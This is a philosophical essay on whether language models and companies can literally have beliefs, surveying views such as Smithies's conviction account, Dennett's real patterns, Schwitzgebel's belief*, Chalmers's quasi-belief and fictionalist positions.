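Most of a language model's internal states may be more like these states than like beliefs. A representation that marks a noun as plural may only help the model choose the right verb. A model can also explain the rule about verbs and subjects because its training text included grammar books, while a different state controls the order of its own words. Researchers who found the state that controls word order would have found something like the ordinary speaker's hidden rule. Only the state behind the explanation would be a candidate for the grammarian's belief.

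### Belief as a feeling of conviction

Smithies gives feeling a larger role in belief than wide dispositionalists do, who count it as one disposition among many. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, he holds that to believe that p is just to feel convinced that p, or to be disposed to feel convinced. He recalls doubting at first that Joe Biden would win the 2020 American presidential election, growing more confident as the votes came in, and feeling convinced after the decisive results. He takes conviction to be a distinctive feeling that differs from confidence and doubt and does not consist of bodily sensations or inner speech.

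Smithies's main argument concerns a version of Lewis's madman. Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife. He has hardly any evidence for this, and his conviction has none of the usual effects, such as making him worry about her or call the police. A functionalist who looks only at Karl has to deny that he believes it. Smithies objects that Karl is obviously irrational, because he is convinced without evidence and does nothing about it. Merely imagining an impostor without evidence would not be irrational. Karl is breaking the norms that apply to beliefs, and Smithies argues that any state those norms apply to is a belief.

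Lewis could answer that Karl has the belief because his state plays the normal role in most humans. According to Smithies, Lewis has no such answer for a mad Martian that is the only one of its kind, because no population exists in which its conviction plays the normal role.

If this argument succeeds, feeling convinced is enough for belief. It does not follow that belief requires the feeling, which is the claim needed to exclude companies and language models. Smithies defends that claim in a 2019 blog post, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (also the title of a work by Stich). He thinks zombies could represent the world, but that their counterparts to our beliefs, which he calls "z-liefs", would not be beliefs because they would not be justified or unjustified, rational or irrational.

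Yet people do criticise companies in these terms. If the charger company goes on treating its chargers as safe after hundreds of fires, we call its view unreasonable. Smithies could say that we are really criticising its directors or staff. That reply works if the board read the reports and dismissed them, but it works less well if the reports went to an office that had closed, because then there may be no individual who ignored the evidence.

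Malmgren suggests instead that norms of rationality apply to an attitude because its owner can become aware of it by introspection and reflection, and can revise it directly by deliberating. She is writing about people, but it is not obvious that these conditions require any feeling of conviction. A committee can find its view in the minutes, discuss it and vote to change it. One could ask whether reading the minutes is enough like introspection, but that is a question about how the committee works.

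She also doubts that belief could consist only of a disposition to judge. She finds it very implausible that someone could believe that p without any tendency to reconsider in light of evidence, unless something was interfering. Real patients with Capgras delusion, who think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, are not counterexamples, because their illness may be blocking inferences that the belief would normally lead to.

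Malmgren cannot find the feeling of conviction in her own experience. She notices relief, surprise or satisfaction when she reaches some conclusions, but no feeling that belongs to judging itself. Other philosophers report that they do find it. Perhaps people differ, in which case some believers lack the feeling. Or perhaps Malmgren has it and overlooks it, or Smithies mistakes something else for it. Either mistake would be awkward for Smithies, because he thinks introspection is a very secure source of knowledge about one's own experience.

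Conviction and conduct also conflict in less extreme cases than Karl's. Schwitzgebel describes a teacher called Juliet who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but expects less of her black students and is surprised when they do best. Smithies says she believes in equality but fails to act and react as that belief requires. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no definite answer to whether she believes it, because she has only some of the relevant dispositions. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, likewise opposes giving speech and conscious judgement priority over action. If Schwitzgebel and Marley-Payne are right, a company that proclaims equal pay and underpays women is in much the same position as Juliet, and its statement and its payroll would both be evidence about what it believes.

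### Beliefs and groups without experience

Crane, in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, argues that beliefs are never conscious, because a belief is a lasting state and a conscious thought is an event. When the video reminds Kai about garden snails, Kai has a conscious thought with the same content as the belief, but in Crane's view the belief itself does not become conscious.

If Crane is right, we can't argue that belief requires consciousness because beliefs are conscious. But a system that is never conscious might still be unable to believe anything, because belief could be an unconscious state that must be able to produce conscious judgements. Overgaard and Salice can therefore remain neutral about Crane's view. Crane (2017) adds that a person's unconscious outlook is often less specific and coherent than the sentences we use to report it. So the lack of a definite answer about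 what a chatbot believes would not by itself distinguish it from a person.

Szanto (2014), in *How to Share a Mind*, defends a "zombie conception" of group minds, in which the group has a mind but no experience. To have a mind, he argues, a group must have goals and representations of the world, keep its views reasonably consistent and responsive to evidence, and combine them into a single point of view from which it can work out what to believe and do. Suppose Paul and Mary intend to garden together tomorrow. This shared intention is not enough for a shared mind, but if they also have a joint view about what to do if it rains, they have the beginnings of one, because that view can modify their plan without their having to form a new plan.

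Such a group has no feelings and no direct awareness of what it thinks. It can learn its views only through votes, records and discussion, and it may be wrong about them. Szanto argues that it can still announce its conclusions, check them against its other commitments and correct them. He sees no reason to require more than this for having mental states, since "mental" and "conscious" do not mean the same thing.

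Szanto's conditions provide another account of endorsement, on which a group endorses p when p has survived assessment against its other views and guides its later reasoning and action. Overgaard and Salice consider a simpler proposal, that a group endorses p if it is disposed to act in ways such as issuing statements and taking legal action. They object that if dispositions to act are enough for a group, they should be enough for a person too, and then the commander would believe his own assumption. Gilbert replies that individuals should not set the standard for groups. Overgaard and Salice argue that this leaves a similar problem, because people's hidden knowledge of grammar might meet the looser standard.

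Functionalists should accept their demand for equal treatment, since functionalists make the same demand for Martians, but the standards can still be strict. The commander has not assessed the evidence and concluded that the enemy is on the hill, and he would disown the claim if headquarters asked. The ordinary speaker has nothing to assess the rule of grammar against. Szanto's conditions exclude both cases, but a well-organised company might still meet them.

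But his groups depend on conscious people. He requires each member to be consciously aware of the group and its point of view, so his account does not show that a machine with no conscious parts could have a mind. Overgaard and Salice deny that the members' consciousness can help the group at all. Suppose Jack is partly made of tiny people, some of whom consciously know a rule of grammar that he can't state. Jack still doesn't believe the rule. The functionalist can agree, because what the tiny people know has not reached the rest of Jack's thinking. If they passed it on, so that Jack could state the rule and teach it, the functionalist would say he had come to believe it.

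### Whether access is enough

Defenders of group belief can accept that a believer must have access to what it believes, and reply that access consciousness is enough. Tollefsen denies that groups are phenomenally conscious, but suggests that acting on intentions requires access consciousness. In 2016, List wrote that group agents can certainly have "consciousness as awareness", by which he meant something close to access. The charger company has this kind of consciousness if its staff can find the record that the chargers are safe, reason from it, cite it to an inspector and rely on it in new designs.

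Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything without experience could have access consciousness. Access consciousness and experience may be one property, or access may depend on experience as a glass's fragility depends on its structure. Block describes a patient who considers himself blind but can read words in a small part of his visual field. The patient has no experience of seeing the words and says he just knows what they are. Block takes this to be a case of access without experience. But the patient has many other experiences, and Block denies that a creature with none could have access consciousness.

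This is partly a dispute about what should be called "consciousness". If Block is right about the word, we can say that the company's record is available to the company without calling that consciousness. We would still have to ask why belief should require more than availability.

Overgaard and Salice also argue that availability alone cannot explain conscious recall, and that the explanation needs phenomenal consciousness. In their example, Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole. While he is looking for beer in the fridge, this information is available to him, but he isn't thinking about penguins. Adding a further state that represents his belief would not help, because that state could also be available without his thinking about it.

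The example shows that having information available is different from using it, but a functionalist can describe the use too. When a film-maker asks Jack where to find penguins, he retrieves the information, answers her question and starts looking for a ship to Antarctica. He probably has some experience while doing this, but the example doesn't show that the experience, rather than his use of the information, makes it something he takes to be true. Overgaard and Salice grant that they have not ruled out every other explanation, and leave it to their opponents to provide one.

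Researchers can test for access in a language model. They could start with the representation of "rabbit" that guided Claude's rhyme, and find out how widely available its content is by checking whether the model can also report it when asked and use it in an unrelated task. Success at both would be evidence of access. But because these tests measure only what the representation does, success wouldn't be evidence that there is anything it is like to be the model, unless access and experience turn out to be the same. A chatbot's statement that it feels certain is no better evidence of experience, because the chatbot learned to write from the words of people who do have such feelings and could produce the same statement without having any.

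### If a group or a model is conscious

Overgaard and Salice suggest that anyone who believes in group minds might do better to argue that groups are conscious. In 2015, Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists, who hold that minds are wholly material, should presumably accept that very unfamiliar creatures could be conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who talk and act much as we do but have insect colonies in their heads instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, being made of many separate animals does not prevent consciousness. The United States, considered as a whole with its citizens as parts, also takes in information, passes huge amounts of it between its parts, monitors itself and responds to threats. A materialist who denies that it is conscious then has to explain what it lacks, though one could instead reject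 materialism.

Szanto objects to group consciousness because every experience belongs to a single subject. If a group's experiences had a subject, he argues, that subject would be an individual and not a collective. But this may only be a point about the word "collective". Schwitzgebel could agree that the United States would be one subject, and add that it has millions of people as parts.

Overgaard and Salice require a believer to be disposed to judge the particular content consciously, so being conscious would not be enough to make the United States a believer. It might have some dim experience and still be unable to judge that its tariffs are too high. The same subject must also have both the experience and the disposition. If the computer chips had experiences, but only the conversation running on them had states that played the role of a belief about the boiler, neither the chips nor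 the conversation would meet the requirement.

A stranger consequence of Smithies's view is that a conscious company could believe the opposite of everything in its records, because he thinks conviction is enough for belief whatever its causes and effects. Suppose the charger company felt convinced that its chargers were dangerous, but kept using them in its own buildings, designing new products around them and investigating customers who complained. Smithies would have to say it believed they were dangerous, whereas a functionalist would say it believed they were safe, and she could support this with evidence anyone can examine.

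## Whether the attributions are literal or only useful

Suppose a doctor says, "The model believes the patient has kidney disease," and an analyst says of a furniture maker building a second factory, "The company believes the market will grow." Both sentences are useful, since the doctor's colleagues can expect the model to recommend screening and the company's suppliers can expect larger orders. But a sentence can be useful without being true. Navigators have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the earth, though there is no such sphere.

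There are four main positions on such sentences:

| Position | "The model believes the patient has kidney disease" | "The company believes the market will grow" |
|---|---|---|
| Literally true in the sense used of people | The model has the same kind of attitude as a doctor who believes this, and is mistaken if the patient is healthy | The company has a belief of its own, just as its analysts have theirs |
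| True in a weaker or related sense | The model has a state that does part of what a doctor's belief does, such as guiding advice | The company has a settled view that guides its investments, but lacks something that people's beliefs have |
| Useful fiction | False, but pretending that it is true helps people predict and use the model's replies | False, but a handy way to talk about what the directors think and will do |
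| Mistake | False and misleading, so it is better to say that the model produced a high probability | False and misleading, so it is better to name the people who made the forecast |

Someone can take attributions of belief to AI systems and groups literally and still reject them. A doctor might use "believes" of an AI model exactly as she uses it of people, and conclude that the model has no belief about a particular patient because its answer changes with the wording of the question. People who regard such attributions as fiction and people who regard them as a mistake agree that the attributions are false, but disagree about whether to keep using them.

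Shanahan comes close to calling it a mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model. He warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" are philosophically loaded and tempt people to see AI systems as more human than they are. Other critics say more bluntly that a language model is just a statistical algorithm. Cappelen and Dever call this a fallacy, because a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars. To rule out beliefs, the critics would have to show that a model only predicts text, in a sense of "predict" that excludes believing, which is the point in dispute.

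### Real patterns

Interpretivists seem to make belief a matter of usefulness, because they attribute whatever beliefs best predict a system's behaviour. Dennett denied that this makes beliefs unreal. In 1991 he argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list.

In a row of 1,000 lamps, ten lit lamps might alternate with ten dark ones, except for 12 lamps in the wrong state. Recording each lamp's state separately takes 1,000 binary digits. A shorter description states the rule and lists the exceptions. Ten binary digits can identify any lamp (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the 12 exceptions take 120 digits, and the rule adds only a little more. The pattern is real despite the exceptions, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

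Dennett thought that beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone but would miss that he could have placed the same order with many other movements, such as telephoning instead of typing. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a similar pattern in language models. One number, the estimated degree of belief about a patient, predicted much of what a model did in response to sixteen prompts. Someone who followed the billions of calculations behind each reply could easily overlook that number.

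As Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Dennett contrasted his position with Fodor's "industrial strength Realism", on which beliefs are distinct structures in the brain, but he also refused to treat beliefs as convenient inventions. He compared them to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a ship's centre of gravity by taking the ship apart, but some ships really do have one so high that they are likely to capsize. Dennett therefore saw no need to choose between calling belief attributions true and calling them useful, because he thought they are useful because they describe something real.

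One drawback of this view, which Dennett accepted, is that when two interpreters find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, there may be no fact about which of them is right. One analyst might say that the furniture maker believes the market will grow, and another that it expects no growth and is building the factory to frighten off a competitor. If both predicted the company's behaviour equally well, Dennett would see nothing further to discover, but a functionalist could look for the forecast that the board relied on.

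A pattern can also be real without being a belief, as the lamps show. Dennett answers the charge that belief attributions describe nothing, but a functionalist still has to find out whether the pattern comes from a state with the role of a belief.

### Belief with an asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues for superficialism, the view that what someone believes depends only on fairly accessible facts about them. These facts are their dispositions to behave, to have experiences, and to enter other mental states that we could define in terms of behaviour and experience. Brain structure matters only because it supports these dispositions. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like.

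Schwitzgebel defends this partly by asking why people care about beliefs. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan is disposed to act, think and feel about them exactly as she does, but his mind is organised quite differently. We could keep the word "belief" for Trina's state and call Jordan's "schmelief". But someone buying a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what the two have in common, and would use it for new acquaintances too, without knowing how their minds were organised. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that more useful word.

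Like other wide dispositionalists, he thinks that a system without experiences could be at best an in-between case of a believer. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. So he introduces the term "belief*". A system has a belief* if it has the right dispositions to behave and to enter other states that could be defined by behaviour alone. Roughly, a language model believes* that p if it consistently says so when asked, uses p where p is relevant, rarely denies p or claims ignorance, and draws the obvious conclusions from p. These dispositions must also be fairly stable until the model receives evidence against p.

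Schwitzgebel found in 2025 that language models did not generally meet these conditions. In March of that year he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. He thought that models of the time probably lacked a belief* about this, but had one about the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder's later results with stronger models are better evidence of beliefs* about patients. But Smolin and Wilder repeated the patient's details in every prompt, so they tested only part of the stability that Schwitzgebel requires.

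He expects talk of belief to be hardest to avoid with robots. Suppose a nursing robot puts a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, it goes to the drawer, finds them gone, and says, "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" People will naturally say that it believed the pills were in the drawer. Few will keep the asterisk, and eventually "belief" may come to mean what "belief*" means now.

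Such a change would make the sentence "The robot believes something" literally true, but it would not show that the sentence is true today. If English speakers came to use "fish" for everything that lives in the sea and has fins, they could truly say that whales are fish, but this would not show that today's biologists are wrong to deny it.

Krzysztof Posłajko, who wrote *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), thinks that the everyday concept of belief involves more than Schwitzgebel allows, because people think of beliefs as stored inner states that cause behaviour. He thinks that if there are no such states, or if they don't form a robust natural kind, the concept is misleading and needs revision. He still holds that belief attributions can be true as well as useful, and that people are wrong only about what sort of thing beliefs are. He calls his position anti-realist.

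Schwitzgebel replies that everyday thinking about belief contains both deep and superficial strands. People do say that someone acted because of what she believed, but this doesn't show that they have a stored inner cause in mind. We also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. He adds that everyday kinds can be real enough without being natural kinds, and again uses fish as his example. He thinks Posłajko should welcome talk of AI beliefs, since on Posłajko's view no hidden fact about belief prevents us from extending the word where this is useful.

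If Posłajko is right, a functionalist can defend the literal truth of an attribution without showing that beliefs are a deep natural kind. The functionalist can also reasonably ask critics to apply the same standard to people and machines. If a sentence about Ann's beliefs can be true even though she has no separate stored item for each belief, then a sentence about a language model's beliefs isn't false just because the model lacks such items.

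### Quasi-belief

Chalmers wants to discuss what language models do without first settling whether they believe anything. He stipulates that a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, according to an appropriate interpretation scheme. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, so he can remain neutral about whether interpretivism is true.

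The term "quasi-belief" is useful in practice. A programmer may want to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or for Windows, because this affects which commands it will use. She can say that it quasi-believes the code is for Linux without first settling whether it literally believes this. People have quasi-beliefs too, since their behaviour is interpretable in the same way, so the term does not mean "fake belief". The claim that a model has only quasi-beliefs goes further and needs its own argument.

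Congdon objects that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question, since we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-belief is a belief. That is true, but the term was meant to postpone the question. Doing so would be a fault only if someone offered quasi-belief as an answer, for example to a lawyer who asked whether a company had sincerely believed its own forecast.

Congdon also thinks that quasi-states are too easy to have. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. One could say that it had a quasi-desire to know more about the user, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not seem to be one of degree. Chalmers could answer that an appropriate interpretation scheme would exclude ELIZA, because someone who wants to know more about a person will normally use what she learns,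 and ELIZA hardly did. But then whether a system has quasi-states depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate", and Chalmers needs to say how strict the scheme is.

An opposite worry is that language models are too inconsistent to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on subjects where its answers vary. On his view, a model could quasi-believe that kidney disease is dangerous but have no quasi-belief about whether waffles are better than eggs.

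### The case for taking the words literally

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Their general argument starts from what anyone can observe in a conversation: ChatGPT understands questions, answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and that knowing something requires believing it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions require intentions, which require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans.

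They insist that this is not functionalism. They treat correct answers as evidence of belief and take no position on whether belief consists in any pattern of causes and effects, so they think Block's China brain does not undermine their argument. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could conceivably be found in the same position.

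The argument depends heavily on its first step, Cappelen and Dever's claim that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put our accuracy well above 99%. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker, and ELIZA did not fool people for long. But we acquired this record with people, animals and household objects. A bank clerk who never accepts toy money may still accept a good forgery, because the forger has copied the features she checks. Similarly, developers train language models on text by people who have beliefs, so the models could produce the usual signs of belief because they learned them from that text. Our past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to our accuracy about language models, though this does not show that they lack beliefs.

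Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are speaking literally when they describe models in mental terms. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and repeat the directions. We can also say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered the question", which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT.

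These tests are good evidence about what speakers mean, but not about whether they are right. People who said the sun travels round the earth meant it literally but were wrong. The examples also concern telling, answering and finding errors rather than believing. A doctor who says the model believes the patient has kidney disease might, if challenged, say they meant only that its answers imply this. The test gives a clearer result for companies. "The analyst and the company both believe that the market will grow" is an ordinary sentence, whereas "Ann and the stock market are both depressed" sounds like a joke.

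Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that the everyday practice of attributing mental states to language models gives us some reason to accept these attributions, though other evidence can defeat that reason. They limit this claim to states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge, and ask for much more caution about conscious experience. They also think we should read these attributions literally unless someone offers a more plausible reading.

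Grzankowski and colleagues' reason is that we have to judge other people's minds from outside too, not that so many users can't be wrong. If we had corresponded for a lifetime with a pen-pal we had never met, we would conclude that the pen-pal had a mind. It would be arbitrary to withdraw this conclusion merely on learning that the pen-pal was a machine. We might withdraw it for a better reason, and they examine two.

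One reason for doubt is that a model's abilities may be fragile. If a student passes her own tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but warn against applying it to isolated failures. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" and so have no direct access to its letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, although the ark was Noah's.

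The other possible reason is that if training on human text explains why a model talks as it does, we may not need beliefs to explain it. Grzankowski and colleagues do not think this defeats every attribution. A functionalist can agree, since training might have produced the replies by producing states that work as beliefs. Shevlin gives a case where the objection is stronger. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small vending business in its offices, and the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Training explains this statement well, because people write such things about themselves. The model could also do nothing else that corresponded to the statement. A belief about a patient is different if it also affects the model's bets, advice and conclusions.

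The same approach suits companies. People have long talked about what companies believe, which gives us a reason to take an attribution of belief seriously until we learn, for example, that the board approved a forecast only to get a loan.

### Chatbots as characters in a game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who treat a chatbot's words as meaningful are usually playing a game of make-believe. In such a game, real objects serve as props that determine what the players should imagine. If a banana stands for a dagger in a play and the actor drops it, the audience should imagine that he has dropped a dagger. A chatbot's output is also a prop. In Mallory's view, it has no literal meaning, because most theories of meaning require intentions, conventions or causal connections that chatbots lack. But when the text appears on the screen, the user should imagine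 that a character has said something.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that even short conversations with a program could make normal people delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed she was talking to a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

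Mallory also explains how people can learn facts from a fiction. We can tell someone where Crotone is by saying that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, though Italy is not a boot. Likewise, "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is false on his account, but the listener learns from it when to arrive. A fictionalist can say the same about the model and the patient. In the game, a character believes that the patient has kidney disease, and the doctor learns from this that the model has actually found signs of disease in the records. She should trust the model only as much as any other equally accurate instrument.

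Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't treat chatbots as they treat props. Pretending takes effort, and people eventually stop. People who are pretending can also choose how the game continues. If a stick that stands for a sword breaks, the players can decide that the sword has broken too or carry on as if it were whole. But nobody decides that this time a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about films. This last point is not decisive, because Mallory thinks we also use pocket calculators through make-believe, and their users don't choose what each numeral means each time. A game can have fixed rules if its purpose is to get information.

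Shevlin raises a harder question for anyone who holds that the mental states are only fictional. When an actor plays an angry man, we can predict what the character will do because the actor has real beliefs and intentions about the part. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs, why do predictions based on its character's beliefs succeed? The patterns in human text may explain this for early models. That explanation is less satisfying for an assistant that reads new documents, searches the web and changes its plan in response to what it finds. Some state of the system has to carry the new information to the later decision, and a functionalist will want to know whether that state plays the role of a belief.

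Mallory wrote about the chatbots of 2023 and thought some future systems might really use language. He also separates the question of whether a neural network contains representations from the question of whether its text means anything. A functionalist could therefore accept his view that a model's words are props and still find belief-like states in the network that produces them.

### Fictions about groups

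Quinton wrote in 1975 that it is "plainly metaphorical" to speak of groups as having beliefs and making decisions. He thought such talk refers indirectly to the members, so he could still accept that it conveys truths. On his view, "The company believes the market will grow" would be a figurative way to say that its directors, or most of them, believe this.

Pettit (2014) rejects this view in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. In his terms, a group agent would be an expressive fiction if talk of its agency were only metaphor, as Quinton thought. It would be a pragmatic fiction if the agency really belonged to some individual or set of individuals, and a theoretical fiction if we could explain the social world equally well without it. Pettit argues against all three views and defends a strong realism about group agents.

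The discursive dilemma, which he and List had described, is a serious problem for Quinton's translation. Suppose the furniture maker's directors, like the three employees, vote on the premises and derive their forecast from the results. The company could then build its factory because of a forecast that none of them believes. If the analyst's sentence were a metaphor for what the directors believe, it would be false, yet it would correctly predict what the company does.

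The same case counts against treating the company as a mask for one director, since no director's own view matches the forecast. It is less of a problem for someone who regards group agents as theoretical fictions, who can explain the decision by the directors' votes and their willingness to follow the procedure. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) challenges List and Pettit's realism and asks whether group agency is just a fiction. He had earlier argued that talk of agency adds little to our predictions, but allowed that we may still be right to hold some groups responsible. So there could be good legal reasons to talk as if the company had beliefs even if it had none. Moen's challenge is a stronger objection to Pettit, who says we need group agents in our theories, than to a functionalist, who requires only that something in the company play the role of a belief.

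### Belief-like to a greater or lesser extent

Shevlin proposes that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These could include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information, and how closely it is tied to emotion.

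How belief-like a state is differs from how confident the believer is. A model might assign a 95% probability to kidney disease, but its state might be only slightly belief-like because it disappears when the conversation ends. A person who is only 60% sure might be in a fully belief-like state.

Human states vary in these respects too. People form and drop beliefs about the weather without much feeling, but may defend a political conviction for life. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that some delusions lie halfway between belief and imagination. Patients with Capgras delusion, for example, say that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often do not work out who the impostor is or why it happened. If we can describe such patients without insisting that they either believe this or don't, we can describe machines in the same way.

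Shevlin compares belief with vision. Light changes the voltage of light-sensitive cells in one direction in vertebrate eyes and in the opposite direction in the eyes of many insects. A biologist who studies only vertebrates may define vision by the first mechanism, but one who studies animals in general needs a broader definition. Similarly, psychologists might find a kind of state that people and language models share, even if models lack some features of human belief. Shevlin doubts that it would be useful to count chess computers as having such a state, since they use their information only to play chess. A language model has information on almost every subject and can combine information from different subjects.

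Companies would have a different profile. The furniture maker may keep its forecast for years, longer than most instances of a language model last, but take months to respond to bad sales figures. A supplier would learn more from a list of such differences than from being told only that the company believes in growth. The list doesn't settle when the word "believes" applies, but many ordinary words have vague boundaries, and "the company believes the market will grow" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

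### Whether a functionalist can stop at "useful"

On a functionalist view, a state that plays the role of a belief is a belief, just as a brick holding a door open is a doorstop. Some functionalists may still want to say that a model's state plays this role but that calling it a belief is merely useful, which is hard to defend. Anyone who says the attribution is merely useful has to deny that the state really plays the role, or say what else a belief requires.

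The further requirement might be consciousness, answerability to norms, or a particular mechanism. Shevlin points out that people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, can accurately solve puzzles that most people solve by rotating an imagined object. We don't conclude that they have imagery, because "imagery" applies only to a particular way of solving the puzzle. Shevlin thinks "belief" is a shallower concept that places few restrictions on the mechanism. A functionalist needs this to be true, since otherwise a state could play the whole role of a belief and still not be one because of its mechanism.

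The reasoning also fails if someone infers from the usefulness of an attribution that something in the system plays the role of a belief. We could easily predict the hospital's risk calculator by treating it as a believer, but its score does not combine with other information as a belief would. Similarly, someone who assumes that the furniture maker believes in growth might predict its orders correctly for a year, even though the orders follow from a contract that nobody has reviewed.

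A state may also play only part of the role of a belief. Suppose the model's estimate affects its advice about screening and painkillers, but is lost at the end of the conversation. A functionalist who thinks beliefs must be able to last for weeks will say the model has something weaker than a belief, while one who requires less will call the estimate a full belief. Calling the attribution "merely useful" would be misleading, because the estimate does guide the advice, but whether the attribution is literally true depends on how we define the role, which everyday usage may not settle.

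Even when a state plays the whole role of a belief, a sentence reporting it may name the wrong believer or the wrong content. If the estimate belongs to one instance, "the model believes the patient has kidney disease" is shorthand, and it is false if "the model" means the trained network that other doctors are also using. If the furniture maker's board would have approved any forecast that satisfied the bank, the state guiding its building plans may be a belief about what the bank will lend, even though the forecast in the minutes is about the market.
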